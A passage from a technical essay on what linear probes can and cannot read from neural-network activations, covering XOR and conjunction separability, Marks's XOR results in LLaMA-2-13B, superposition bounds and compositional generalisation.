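| if A then B | −x1 + x2 + 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For XOR, the positive cases are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the negative cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). The convex hulls of the two classes meet there, so no linear probe classifies all four cases correctly. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits the observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

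A probe can still get three of the four corners right, for instance by computing "A or B". If the four combinations are equally common, that gives 75% accuracy, which can look like partial success. But the AUROC is always 0.5, the chance level, because any choice of weights correctly ranks exactly two of the four pairs of a positive and a negative corner, counting ties as half.

The failure occurs only if the dataset contains all four combinations. If no texts are both French and a question, XOR agrees with "A or B" on every example, so a probe for "A or B" will be just as accurate at predicting XOR. Counting the examples of each combination can catch this problem before one claims that a probe reads an XOR.

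A Boolean function gives a yes or a no for every combination of its yes-or-no inputs. With two inputs, a hyperplane can separate the yes cases from the no cases for every function except XOR and its negation, but separable functions soon become rare as the number of inputs grows.

| Features | Boolean functions | Separable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
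| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

Some properties aren't linearly separable even though their rules contain no negation and no "exactly one". One example is "the text mentions a person and a price, or a city and a date", with one coordinate for each of the four features. The positive cases (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The negative cases (1, 0, 1, 0), a person and a city, and (0, 1, 0, 1), a price and a date, have the same average, so no hyperplane can separate the positive cases from the negative ones.

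XOR probably also explains why linear probes on the Othello model read "my stone" so much better than "black stone". A stone is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and White is to move. That is the negation of an XOR, so adding the directions for "mine" and for whose turn it is doesn't give a direction for "black". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that small non-linear probes could still recover the colour, with an error as low as 1.7% on the board's squares.

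One extra dimension is enough to make XOR separable. If an activation has a third entry x3 = x1·x2, the readout x1 + x2 − 2·x3 is 1 when exactly one feature holds and 0 otherwise. Any third entry that keeps the four corners from lying in one plane makes all 16 functions separable. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses Cover's count to argue that thousands of dimensions turn a linear threshold into a nearly universal classifier.

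A guarantee requires exact separation. By Radon's theorem, which *On the Solvability of the XOR Problem by Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) applies to XOR, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect, so no hyperplane separates them. A model with 5,120 entries per activation can therefore make every possible split separable for at most 5,121 points. That is enough for every Boolean function of 12 features, which have 4,096 combinations, but not of 13, which have 8,192.

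### Bands, magnitudes and circles

Suppose an activation encodes the temperature of bathwater along a straight line, and the property is "lukewarm". Water at 20 °C is cold, at 40 °C lukewarm and at 60 °C hot. The activation for 40 °C is the average of the other two, so a positive case lies inside the hull of the negatives and no hyperplane can separate them. The same is true of any property that holds only in a middle band of a direction. As with XOR, adding an entry to the activation can help. If the activation also contains the square of the temperature t, the readout 80t − t² is 1,600 at 40 °C and 1,200 at both 20 and 60 °C, so a threshold between those values separates lukewarm from the other two cases.

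A network can also use the sign of a readout for one feature and its size for another. Suppose a readout takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, where a positive sign means that the text mentions food and a size of 1 means that it mentions a country. The sign perfectly separates texts that mention food from those that do not. But a difference-of-means probe cannot find a direction for country, because the values for texts that mention a country (−1 and 1) and for those that do not (−3 and 3) both average to 0.

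A small text classifier built as a teaching puzzle contains almost exactly this arrangement. It detects eight features, and one of its layers has 64 entries. Linear probes on that layer had an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the features. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.487 and a non-linear probe had 0.987. The layer encodes this feature along the same direction as food. The projection onto that direction is close to zero when the text mentions a country and far from zero, on either side, when it doesn't. Squaring the projection gave an AUROC of 0.976 for country mentions. Food and countries were statistically independent in the data, so the shared direction does not merely reflect a correlation between them.

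Days of the week arranged in a circle are an intermediate case. A line in the plane of the circle can cut off any run of consecutive days, so "weekend" is separable. The set of Monday, Wednesday and Friday fails the hull test, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Saturday. Of the 128 ways to label seven days yes or no, 44 are separable.

### How convex class regions are in trained networks

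A hyperplane can separate a property only if the regions with and without the property are both convex. "Lukewarm" fails because "not lukewarm" consists of two separate regions, even though the lukewarm region is convex. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has argued that natural human concepts satisfy a weaker condition, which requires only the region with the property to be convex. In his theory of conceptual spaces, where similar things lie close together, any shade between two shades of red is also red.

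One argument for the theory is that people produce convex regions whenever they classify things by the nearest prototype. Another is that convex regions allow learning from few examples, because anything between two known cases of a concept also belongs to it. Combining convex concepts with "and" gives another convex region, but combining them with "or" may not. *The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) builds such a space for pictures of coloured shapes, but gives each concept a bell-shaped distribution instead of a sharp boundary, to allow for vagueness.

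Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured how close to convex the class regions in trained networks are in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*. They took two inputs that a network assigns to the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their activations at some layer, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of those points that the network assigns to the same class. For a second score, which allows for curved arrangements, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and checked whether the shortest path through these links between two members of a class stays within the class.

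Convexity tests covered networks for photographs, wrist-sensor recordings of human activity, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and blood-cell images. In all five, class regions were far more convex than under random labels, and further training on the labels generally increased the scores. Straight-line convexity is guaranteed in the last layer, where the network picks the class with the highest linear score. Each comparison between two classes' scores defines a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex. The networks could therefore have failed the straight-line test only in earlier layers.

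Classes whose regions were more convex before the further training were also recognised better after it. The correlations were 0.24 for convexity measured along straight lines and 0.22 along paths, or about 5% of the variance, though Tětková and colleagues call the association strong.

A linear probe can fail even when the convexity score is high. The network compares several linear scores, and this comparison can pick out a middle band. With scores of −x for cold, 1 for lukewarm and x for hot, lukewarm scores highest when x is between −1 and 1. A single linear probe for "lukewarm or not" fails on the same activations. The practical remedy for such a property is to fit one linear readout per class and choose the class with the highest score.

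### The XORs that LLaMA-2-13B represents

If a network stores A and B along two directions, and nothing else about them, a linear probe cannot read "A xor B" from it. But in January 2024, the researcher Sam Marks reported that linear probes can read the xor of unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested this in a debate about contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels. Marks thought the suggestion absurd and ran the experiment expecting to disprove it.

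Marks used 1,500 statements about where cities are and their 1,500 negations, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." He put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same name. Every example had three features: whether it starts with Alice, whether it contains "not", and whether it is true. He trained the probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the examples for training and the other 20% for testing.

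A model doesn't need to track whether a text either starts with "Alice" or contains "not", but not both, to predict ordinary text. A linear probe still read this property with near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples. The result was the same when the name came at the end, and when the two features were whether random text was followed by "true" or "false" and whether the next word was "banana" or "shed".

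The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. Let m00, m01, m10 and m11 be the average activations for the four combinations of A and B. If A and B only add their own directions, these averages form a parallelogram, and the vector

δ = m00 + m11 − m01 − m10

is zero. The positive and negative hulls for XOR then share the centre of the parallelogram, and no linear probe is perfect. LLaMA-2-13B must have a δ that isn't zero, which means that the fourth corner is out of the plane and an extra dimension is available. The vector is easy to compute, and −δ/2 is the difference-of-means direction for XOR if the four combinations are equally common.

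It also explains another of Marks's results. He subtracted the average negated activation from the negated examples and the average unnegated activation from the others. Linear probes could then no longer read whether "not" was present, but they could still read the XOR. Each subtracted average enters δ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and δ doesn't change.

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices. Probes could still read the single words "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR did no better than 75%, the accuracy it would get by predicting "A or B". The extra dimension therefore depends on something the weights acquired in training.

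Some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%, probably because the dataset was small and balanced. If exactly half of ten statements about India are true and most of the true ones are in the training set, the test set has mostly false ones. A probe that learned to label statements about India as true then does worse than guessing. The low scores disappeared when Marks used 10,000 examples of random text.

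Other attempts gave mixed results. One researcher combined "Alice" and "Bob" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different, unnamed model. Probes read each feature with over 90% accuracy but never exceeded 75% on the XOR of the two, so that model may have had no usable extra dimension for those features. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, a probe beat 75% only in the last layer, at one point during training.

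### Why an unneeded XOR might be readable

One explanation is that any sufficiently rich non-linear network produces such dimensions by accident. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*) passed two simulated hidden quantities through fixed random functions and then through a small network with random weights. With about 100 entries per activation, a linear readout recovered both quantities almost perfectly from the untrained network. XOR is also a function of the inputs, so enough random features should make it linearly readable too.

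The shuffled LLaMA is evidence against the simplest form of this explanation. A small simulation suggests that the explanation also requires redundancy. After ten random layers, the XOR of two input features was readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Transformers do store information redundantly, though perhaps not to that extent.

Marks thought the most likely explanation was that the probe adds up weak signals from features that are useful for other reasons. If A is "the first name is Michael" and B is "the last name is Jordan", it is useful for a model to represent f, "this is Michael Jordan", separately. The readout A + B − 2f then gives the XOR, just as x1 + x2 − 2·x3 did on the square. For "Alice" and "not" there is no such f, but many other features might each correlate slightly with the combination. Marks found this explanation unsatisfying because a near-perfect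 probe would need either very many of these features or a few with very little noise.

Interference between features would have the same effect. If an attention head helps carry both A and B, it carries A slightly less strongly when B is present. The vector the model adds for A then changes slightly with B, and δ is that change. Networks aren't designed to keep their features independent, so I find this the most natural of the accidental explanations. But it predicts a small δ, and we would have to measure δ to distinguish this explanation from the others.

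The XOR could also be useful to the model. "Not" reverses the truth of a statement, so a model that handles negation needs the XOR of "contains 'not'" and "the unnegated claim is true". The model might compute many combinations early on because later layers could need any of them. Usefulness is a less plausible explanation for XORs involving bananas and sheds.

A toy network shows that one layer can provide all these combinations with fewer neurons than there are pairs of inputs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of them on at a time, to output the conjunction of every pair. Each of its 1,000 neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with 0. Nearly every neuron ended up with only two different input weights, roughly 0.1 and −0.25, apparently assigned at random.

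For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups according to their weights on those inputs. The outputs below ignore interference from the other inputs and use a constant of 0.05.

| Inputs | P: 0.1, 0.1 | Q: 0.1, −0.25 | R: −0.25, 0.1 | S: −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0, 1) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

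The readout 4(P + S − Q − R) computes the conjunction, since it is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere. XOR needs no further training, since (Q + R − 2S)/0.15 is 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 at the other two inputs. Newgas notes that some combination of the four groups gives any two-input truth table. When ten or more inputs were on at once, the network tended towards cruder solutions, including one that adds the two inputs, and no linear readout of that sum can compute XOR.

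A probe needs weights about twice as large to read the XOR from these four groups as to read one of the inputs. With a freely chosen constant term, the smallest weight vectors that give exact solutions have lengths of 13.7 and 6.7, respectively. A probe that penalizes large weights will therefore tend to favor the single input over the XOR when both fit the training data.

### What an XOR direction does to generalisation

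Marks worried that readable XORs would stop probes from generalising. Suppose we train a probe for A on data where B is always false, then use it where B is always true. In training, "A xor B" has the same value as A, so the training data cannot distinguish them. When the probe is used, "A xor B" has the opposite value to A.

We can code each feature as 1 for yes and −1 for no, and give A, B and their XOR one direction each, at right angles, with the XOR direction s times as long as the other two. The difference of class means in training is proportional to (1, 0, s), so the probe's readout has size 1 + s² on the training data and 1 − s² once B has changed. If s = 1, the readout after the change is 0 and the probe does no better than chance, even though B was constant in training and so couldn't have correlated with anything.

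Shah replied that basic features are more salient, meaning that activations vary more along their directions than along those of XORs. In the model above, the readout keeps the right sign for any s below 1, but the accuracy it loses depends on the noise. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each direction and s = 0.5, accuracy falls from 98.7% to 91.0%. Marks accepted that salience reduces the problem but said it doesn't remove it, and that he had no good explanation for why basic features should be more salient.

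His data support Shah on the main point. When the directions in his dataset are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, "not" appears in the first and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR is visible only from about the sixth on. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Truth probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones, where there is a reason for the XOR to be salient.

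Salience can't be measured by a probe's accuracy, but it can be measured by reversing the usual regression. Kutluozen and colleagues predict the activations from the properties and calculate how much of the variance the properties explain. With 1,024 entries per activation, that share was about 20% in the random network, 78% in a trained one and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights, although linear readouts recovered the hidden quantities almost perfectly from all three. In six pretrained image models, the same kind of test gave scores above those of a random network but well below those expected if the properties dominated the representation. Because the test is linear, a property stored along a curve also scores low.

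Newer language models show the kind of failure Marks predicted, though perhaps for a different reason. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) fitted linear readouts to Gemma 3's representations of answers to factual and ethical questions, then tested them in other contexts, including one that declares an "opposite day". The representations shifted over the conversations, more so in the versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters than in the one with 4 billion. The presence of an opposite-day instruction is a feature that stays constant in ordinary training data, and changing it reverses the answers. But the experiment didn't isolate an XOR direction, and a conversation also changes many other things.

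If B takes both values equally often in training for each value of A, the XOR of A and B no longer correlates with A and doesn't contribute to the difference of means. Balancing works this way for any feature someone thinks to vary. But 20 other features give 20 XORs with A to balance, or over a million if combinations of several features count, so the method depends on most of those XOR directions being weak.

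## Reading a conjunction with a single linear probe

Marks said in his post about the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B that if one linear probe can read A from an activation and another can read B, then some linear probe can read "A and B". This is true on the four corners of the unit square, because the probe "x1 + x2 > 1.5" makes no mistakes there.

A commenter on the post offered the filled square as a counterexample, with A true when x1 > 0.5 and B true when x2 > 0.5. Each property has a perfect linear probe, but their conjunction has none. The conjunction is false at (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) but true at their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), so it fails the convex-hull test. Marks accepted the counterexample but thought it a bit pathological.

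### How wrong the best line is

Suppose activations fall uniformly on the square. The conjunction holds on the upper right quarter, so a probe that always outputs "no" is wrong 25% of the time. Now take the probe "x1 + x2 > t", with t between 1 and 1.5. It misses a triangle at the inner corner of the quarter, with two sides of length t − 1. It also wrongly says yes on two triangles just outside the quarter, each with two sides of length 1.5 − t. The total error is

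(t − 1)²/2 + (1.5 − t)²

which is smallest at t = 4/3, where it equals 1/12.

| Threshold t | True cases caught | Share of yes verdicts that are right | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 4/3 | 78% | 87.5% | 8.3% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 12.5% |

The AUROC of x1 + x2 for the conjunction is 35/36, or about 0.97, but no threshold on x1 + x2 separates the two classes perfectly. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would probably conclude that the activation encodes "A and B" along a direction, and that a better threshold would remove the remaining errors.

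### Thresholds that err on one side only

The probe is sound at t = 1.5, because if x1 + x2 > 1.5 and x2 is at most 1, then x1 > 0.5, and the same argument works for x2. It is complete at t = 1, because two numbers above 0.5 add up to more than 1. Either property can be enough in practice. A sound probe suits a system that acts on a positive result, and a complete one can serve as a fast first filter before a slower check.

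Both get worse quickly as the conjunction gets longer. With k features on a k-dimensional cube, the sound threshold is k − 0.5, and the probe detects only 1 in k! of the true cases (k! is 1 × 2 × … × k). That is one in 6 for three features, one in 120 for five and one in 3.6 million for ten. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the region where a sound probe outputs yes has to be a pyramid-shaped piece cut from the corner (1, …, 1), extending no more than 0.5 along any edge of the cube. The largest such piece has volume 0.5ᵏ/k!, while the true cases fill a volume of 0.5ᵏ.

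The complete threshold is k/2, where the probe accepts half the cube. With ten features, only one in 512 of the accepted points satisfies the conjunction.

### A margin for the sum

The problem comes from activations near a boundary. At (1, 0.4), a very strong yes for A makes up for a narrow no for B. Marks therefore suggested a more typical case, where activations cluster around the four corners. Suppose the clusters are equally common and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each entry, and a probe is correct when its answer matches the cluster an activation came from. The probe for A is then wrong 0.6% of the time, and "x1 + x2 > 1.5" is wrong about the conjunction 2.9% of the time. That would often be good enough, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because normal distributions have tails.

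A guarantee needs a gap between the two classes. Suppose we have k ε-accurate readouts, one for each property, each within ε of 1 for a yes and within ε of 0 for a no. If all k properties hold, the sum of the readouts is at least

k(1 − ε) = k − kε

If at least one property fails, the sum is at most

(k − 1)(1 + ε) + ε = k − 1 + kε

If each of the k readouts is within ε of its true value (0 or 1) and ε < 1/(2k), their sum is above k − 1/2 when all k properties hold and below it otherwise. A threshold at k − 1/2 therefore classifies every case correctly. This guarantee requires errors below 0.25 for two properties and below 0.05 for ten. The same condition is enough for an "or" of the k properties, with the threshold at 1/2. A conjunction can also include "not A" if 1 − r replaces A's readout r.

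Without further assumptions, no choice of weights can relax this condition. For two properties and ε = 0.25, the readouts (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.25) are both possible for negative cases. A linear probe that rejects both must also reject their midpoint, (0.75, 0.75), which is possible for a positive case. If the readouts must stay between 0 and 1, as on the square, the limit on ε rises to 1/(k + 1), or one third for two properties.

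A probe can separate positive cases from negative ones perfectly, with a wide gap, and still fail this condition if its readout varies too much within each class. Suppose the readout is between 3 and 9 on every positive case and between −9 and −3 on every negative one. If we rescale it so that the middles of the two ranges become 1 and 0, the probe is only 0.25-accurate, which just fails the condition for two properties. In the original units, two weak positives add up to 3 + 3 = 6, and so do a strong positive and a weak negative, 9 − 3 = 6, so a sum of 6 doesn't show whether both properties hold.

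### Combining the verdicts instead

An alternative is to threshold each readout separately and then combine the yes/no results with AND outside the network. This is correct everywhere on the filled square and needs no margin. The yes-region is an intersection of half-spaces, which a single linear probe can't represent. If every probe is sound on the domain, the combined check is also sound, and the same holds for completeness.

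The combined verdict is wrong only if at least one of the probes is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of theirs. This is the union bound, and it doesn't assume that the errors are independent. Ten probes that are each wrong on 1% of cases give a conjunction that is wrong on at most 10%. The flawed probe from the first section, x1 + 0.1·x2 > 0.55, is wrong on 2.5% of the square. Combining it with its mirror image for B gives an error of at most 5%, below the best sum's 8.3%. In the example with normal clusters, combining verdicts reduces the error from 2.9% to 0.6%.

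When the conjunction is rare, a check can have a low total error and still be useless. If A and B hold together in 2% of cases and each probe is wrong on 1%, the errors could include every case where the conjunction is true. The check's error rate would then be 2%, no better than always answering "no". Measuring the error separately on cases where the conjunction holds can rule this out.

### What a further layer adds

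A network can also combine the properties itself in its next layer. Many networks use neurons that compute a weighted sum and then apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies what such a layer can do with properties that a linear readout recovers. It distinguishes weakly represented features, which are separable, from ε-linearly represented ones, which have an ε-accurate readout.

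They argue that separable features may not compose even with the help of another layer. There can be two separable features, they write, for which no layer of any width makes "A and B" separable. Their example is a filled square, and it doesn't show this. On the unit square,

ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

equals the smaller of x1 and x2. It is above 0.5 exactly when both are, so two neurons make the conjunction separable. (Their square runs from −1 to 1 with both thresholds at 0, and the same two neurons work there.) At (0.7, 0.7) the result is 0.7, and at (1, 0.4) it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

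Their argument does prove the weaker claim that no fixed layer allows an ε-accurate readout of the conjunction for ε below one half. When a layer's input changes slightly, its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. But activations such as (0.501, 1) and (0.499, 1) need opposite verdicts, and the square contains such pairs arbitrarily close together. An ε-accurate readout would have to jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between them. The layer can thus make the conjunction separable, but it can't give the next step a value reliably close to 1 or 0.

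Features with accurate readouts do compose. Hänni and colleagues use two neurons that carry the readouts of A and B. If ε is below 0.25, the average of the two is above 3/4 when both properties hold and below 3/4 otherwise, and a threshold at 1/4 gives "A or B". They leave it as an exercise to build a layer that also keeps the error from growing. One solution takes two neurons that receive the sum s of the two readouts:

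[ReLU(s − 1 − 2ε) − ReLU(s − 2 + 2ε)] / (1 − 4ε)

When at least one property fails, s is at most 1 + 2ε, and both terms are 0. When both hold, s is at least 2 − 2ε, and the expression equals 1. The result is exact in both cases, so a later layer can use it in a longer conjunction.

### All pairs from one layer

For inputs that are 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute the conjunction of two inputs, because ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Doing this for every pair among 1,000 inputs would take 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues show that one layer can make all these conjunctions linearly readable with many fewer neurons if the inputs are sparse, meaning that only a few are on at a time. They call this the universal AND.

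The construction connects each input to each neuron with a small probability p, and every connection has weight 1. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it stays at 0 unless at least two of its inputs are on. A linear probe reads the conjunction of two inputs by averaging the neurons that receive both.

As an illustration, take 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05, with three inputs on. Any two inputs share about 25 neurons. The average over those neurons depends on which inputs are on:

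| Inputs that are on | Output of the shared neurons | Typical readout |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the pair, and one other | 1, or 2 if the neuron also receives the other input | 1.05 |
| One of the pair, and two others | 0 unless the neuron receives one of the others | 0.10 |
| Neither of the pair, and three others | 0 unless the neuron receives two of the others | 0.01 |

A readout for one pair therefore picks up little from the other inputs that are on, but only on average over the random connections. A particular pair may share many of its 25 neurons with some third input, and a guarantee has to cover the worst case. To get such a guarantee, Hänni and colleagues set p to log²m/√d, where m is the number of inputs. They show that, with a fixed limit on how many inputs are on, d neurons are enough when d is on the order of log⁸m/ε².

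This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but with ε = 0.1, natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it exceeds that number until there are about 400,000 inputs. The proof probably requires more neurons than necessary, and smaller layers may do well in practice. The toy network that Newgas trained had fewer neurons than pairs and used dense connections instead of sparse ones.

A linear probe can also read the conjunction when the weights are random. Suppose every weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the neurons have zero bias. For a given pair of inputs, we can group the neurons by whether their two weights have the same sign or opposite signs. When only these two inputs are on, the same-sign group has an average output of 0.80 and the opposite-sign group 0.33. When only one input is on, both groups average 0.40. Subtracting the opposite-sign average from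 the same-sign average and dividing by 0.47 therefore gives about 1 when both are on and about 0 when only one is. Other active inputs shrink the difference, so the right scaling depends on how many inputs are on.

Nobody trained this layer to compute conjunctions, so finding that a probe can read "A and B" from a network is weak evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains the XORs that Marks found, since "A xor B" equals A + B − 2·(A and B). However, Marks's result with shuffled weights counts against random mixing as the whole explanation.

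In a real network, the inputs to a layer may be in superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than an activation has entries by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Hänni and colleagues extend the universal AND to such inputs, which requires a width that grows like √m/ε². To stop errors from accumulating in a deep network that repeats this step, they insert a correcting layer after each computing layer. The required width then grows like m^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, again for a fixed limit on active features.

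Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to find a limit to such savings. Suppose one architecture can compute any list of M conjunctions, depending on how we set its parameters. Different lists need different settings, and there are so many lists that the parameters must hold on the order of M·log M bits. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the weights form n × n matrices, n must be at least on the order of √(M·log M), which for a million conjunctions is roughly 4,500 neurons, up to a constant factor. They also give a construction that comes close to the limit.

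The simplest universal AND can use fewer neurons than this limit because its inputs aren't compressed and each conjunction has a separate readout with its own weights, which the limit for compressed outputs doesn't allow. A probe fitted by a researcher is also a separate readout, with weights added to whatever the network stores.

There is some evidence that trained networks find such codes, but it comes from toy models and is disputed. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, a 2026 paper, describes a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 sparse features. A later analysis concluded that the network mostly exploited a mixing term in the set-up. When researchers penalised the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which gives more weight to rare large errors, the network gave each feature a sparse code over the neurons that a linear readout can decode. *Compressed Computation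 under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) compares this code to Hänni and colleagues' random codes, but notes that the network computed ReLUs of continuous numbers, not conjunctions.

### What low interference costs

The margin condition requires readouts to stay accurate whichever other features are active, which is harder when feature directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features stored in one dimension. Linear readouts leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variance when the features are sparse enough.

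The code h = A − B stores two binary features in one dimension. ReLU(h) recovers A and ReLU(−h) recovers B, unless both are on. In that case h is 0, just as when both are off, so no decoder can recover "A and B" from h. The average error is still tiny because A and B are rarely on together.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions it takes to avoid such losses with linear readouts. In their model, the activation is a sum of fixed vectors a₁, …, aₘ weighted by the feature values, at most k of which are nonzero. Applying the weights bᵢ of the readout for feature i gives

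zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other features j

where zᵢ is the value of feature i. The first term should be close to zᵢ, and the rest is interference. The vector aᵢ doesn't have to be at right angles to the other features' vectors. It only has to be nearly at right angles to the other features' readout weights.

To show how many dimensions are enough, the proof gives each feature a vector with random entries of ±1/√d and uses that vector both to store the feature and to read it. Two such vectors have an inner product near 0. If every inner product is below ε/k, then k active features together contribute less than ε. The chance that a given pair exceeds this limit shrinks exponentially with d, and m features form about m²/2 pairs, so d on the order of k²·log m/ε² is enough.

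With a million features and at most ten active, the proof gives about 88,000 dimensions for ε = 0.25, the largest value that works for a conjunction of two features. A conjunction of ten needs ε = 0.05, which raises the number 25-fold to 2.2 million. This is more than one dimension per feature, so giving each feature its own dimension would be simpler.

Typical interference is much smaller than the worst case because the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. With 4,096 dimensions and ten active features, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and an error above 0.25 occurs roughly once in two million readouts. A test on a few thousand examples would almost certainly find no such error, even though the guarantee doesn't hold.

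No other choice of vectors does much better, and this is the harder half of the result. The products bᵢ·aⱼ form an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because the vectors have d entries. Noga Alon proved that a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal.

One large entry isn't enough to make a readout fail, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, each such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about how few links a network can have if every large group contains one, then shows that there are many interfering pairs, so some readout must have interference from at least 2k other features. At least k of these push it in the same direction, and an input that turns on exactly those k gives an error above ε.

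This argument gives the first section's lower bound of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions for linear readouts, compared with k·log(m/k) for non-linear decoding. A non-linear decoder can, for instance, search for the smallest set of feature values that would produce the activation. Ignoring constant factors, a million features with ten active take about 115 dimensions with non-linear decoding and between 500 and 1,400 with linear readouts.

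Garg and colleagues prove that the lower limit on dimensions stays the same when thresholded probes on yes-or-no features only have to give correct verdicts, rather than readouts close to 0 and 1, as long as k is below √m. Applying an increasing function such as ReLU to each readout separately doesn't lower the limit either. Using fewer dimensions requires decoding features jointly, and anyone who does that can compute the conjunction from the decoded values without a linear probe for it.

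### Combinations missing from the training data

Suitable weights may exist without fitting finding them, especially if some combinations never occur in training. In the simplest case, A and B each add their own direction to the activation and nothing else. The readouts r at the four corners then satisfy

r(0, 0) + r(1, 1) = r(0, 1) + r(1, 0)

If we fit the readout to give 1 for yes and −1 for no at three corners, the fourth value follows.

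| Property | Corner missing from training | Readout there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0, 0) | −3 | no, correct |
| A and B | (0, 1) | 1 | yes, wrong |
| A or B | (1, 1) | 3 | yes, correct |
| A xor B | (1, 1) | 3 | yes, wrong |

In the second row, "A and B" agrees with plain B on all three training corners, so the probe learns B.

Real activations may also contain directions for particular combinations, which let a probe fit any labels in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove that these directions don't help the probe with new combinations. Their theory covers a linear readout trained by gradient descent on fixed activations, starting from zero weights. They assume that inputs consist of parts, and that the inner product of two activations depends only on how many parts the inputs share.

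On a new input, such a readout adds up one value for each part and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training. A combination that never occurred contributes nothing, because gradient descent builds the weights from training activations, and none of those contains that combination's direction.

Suppose each input is a pair of statements, and the label says whether both are true. For a pair that wasn't in the training data, the readout is a value for the first statement plus a value for the second. If true statements have high values and false ones low values, a threshold on the sum gives "both are true", and a lower threshold gives "at least one is true". No threshold on such a sum can give "exactly one is true". Lippl and Stachenfeld list AND and OR among the tasks that such a readout can generalise, and XOR among those it can't.

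A probe can still fail on a conjunction that it could in principle get right. Training spreads the probe's weight over every direction that helps fit the training data, including directions specific to particular pairs of parts. Those directions add nothing to the score of a new pair, so its score is weaker. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In one of their examples, the label depends on only one of two parts, and three of the four combinations occur in training. If each part accounts for 40% of the representation and the pair for 20%, the probe's margin on the fourth combination is 0.47, compared with 1 in training. The probe still classifies that combination correctly. In a conjunction, however, the score of a true case must pass a threshold that one true part alone doesn't reach, so a weakened score is more likely to fall short.

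The second problem is that a readout can learn a shortcut. In another task, a context cue determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the training data leave out a quarter of the feature combinations, so the cue alone predicts the answer in two thirds of the remaining cases. Many readouts learned to answer from the cue and got every left-out combination wrong. Image networks trained on versions of the task with digits or photographs also scored below chance on the left-out combinations.

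Networks that can change their internal features sometimes overcome these limits. Small ReLU networks that started from very small weights learned to judge whether two items belong to the same group, an XOR-type task, and generalised to new pairs. A probe can't change the activations it reads, so it could generalise this way only if the network already stored "exactly one is true" along a direction shared by all pairs, which would violate the assumption about inner products. Marks's training data contained all four combinations of each pair of features, so his experiment doesn't show whether LLaMA-2-13B has such directions.

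The training data for an "A and B" probe should therefore include cases where only A holds and cases where only B holds. If the representation just adds a direction for A and a direction for B, the probe doesn't need cases where neither holds.

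## When a linear readout returns exact truth values

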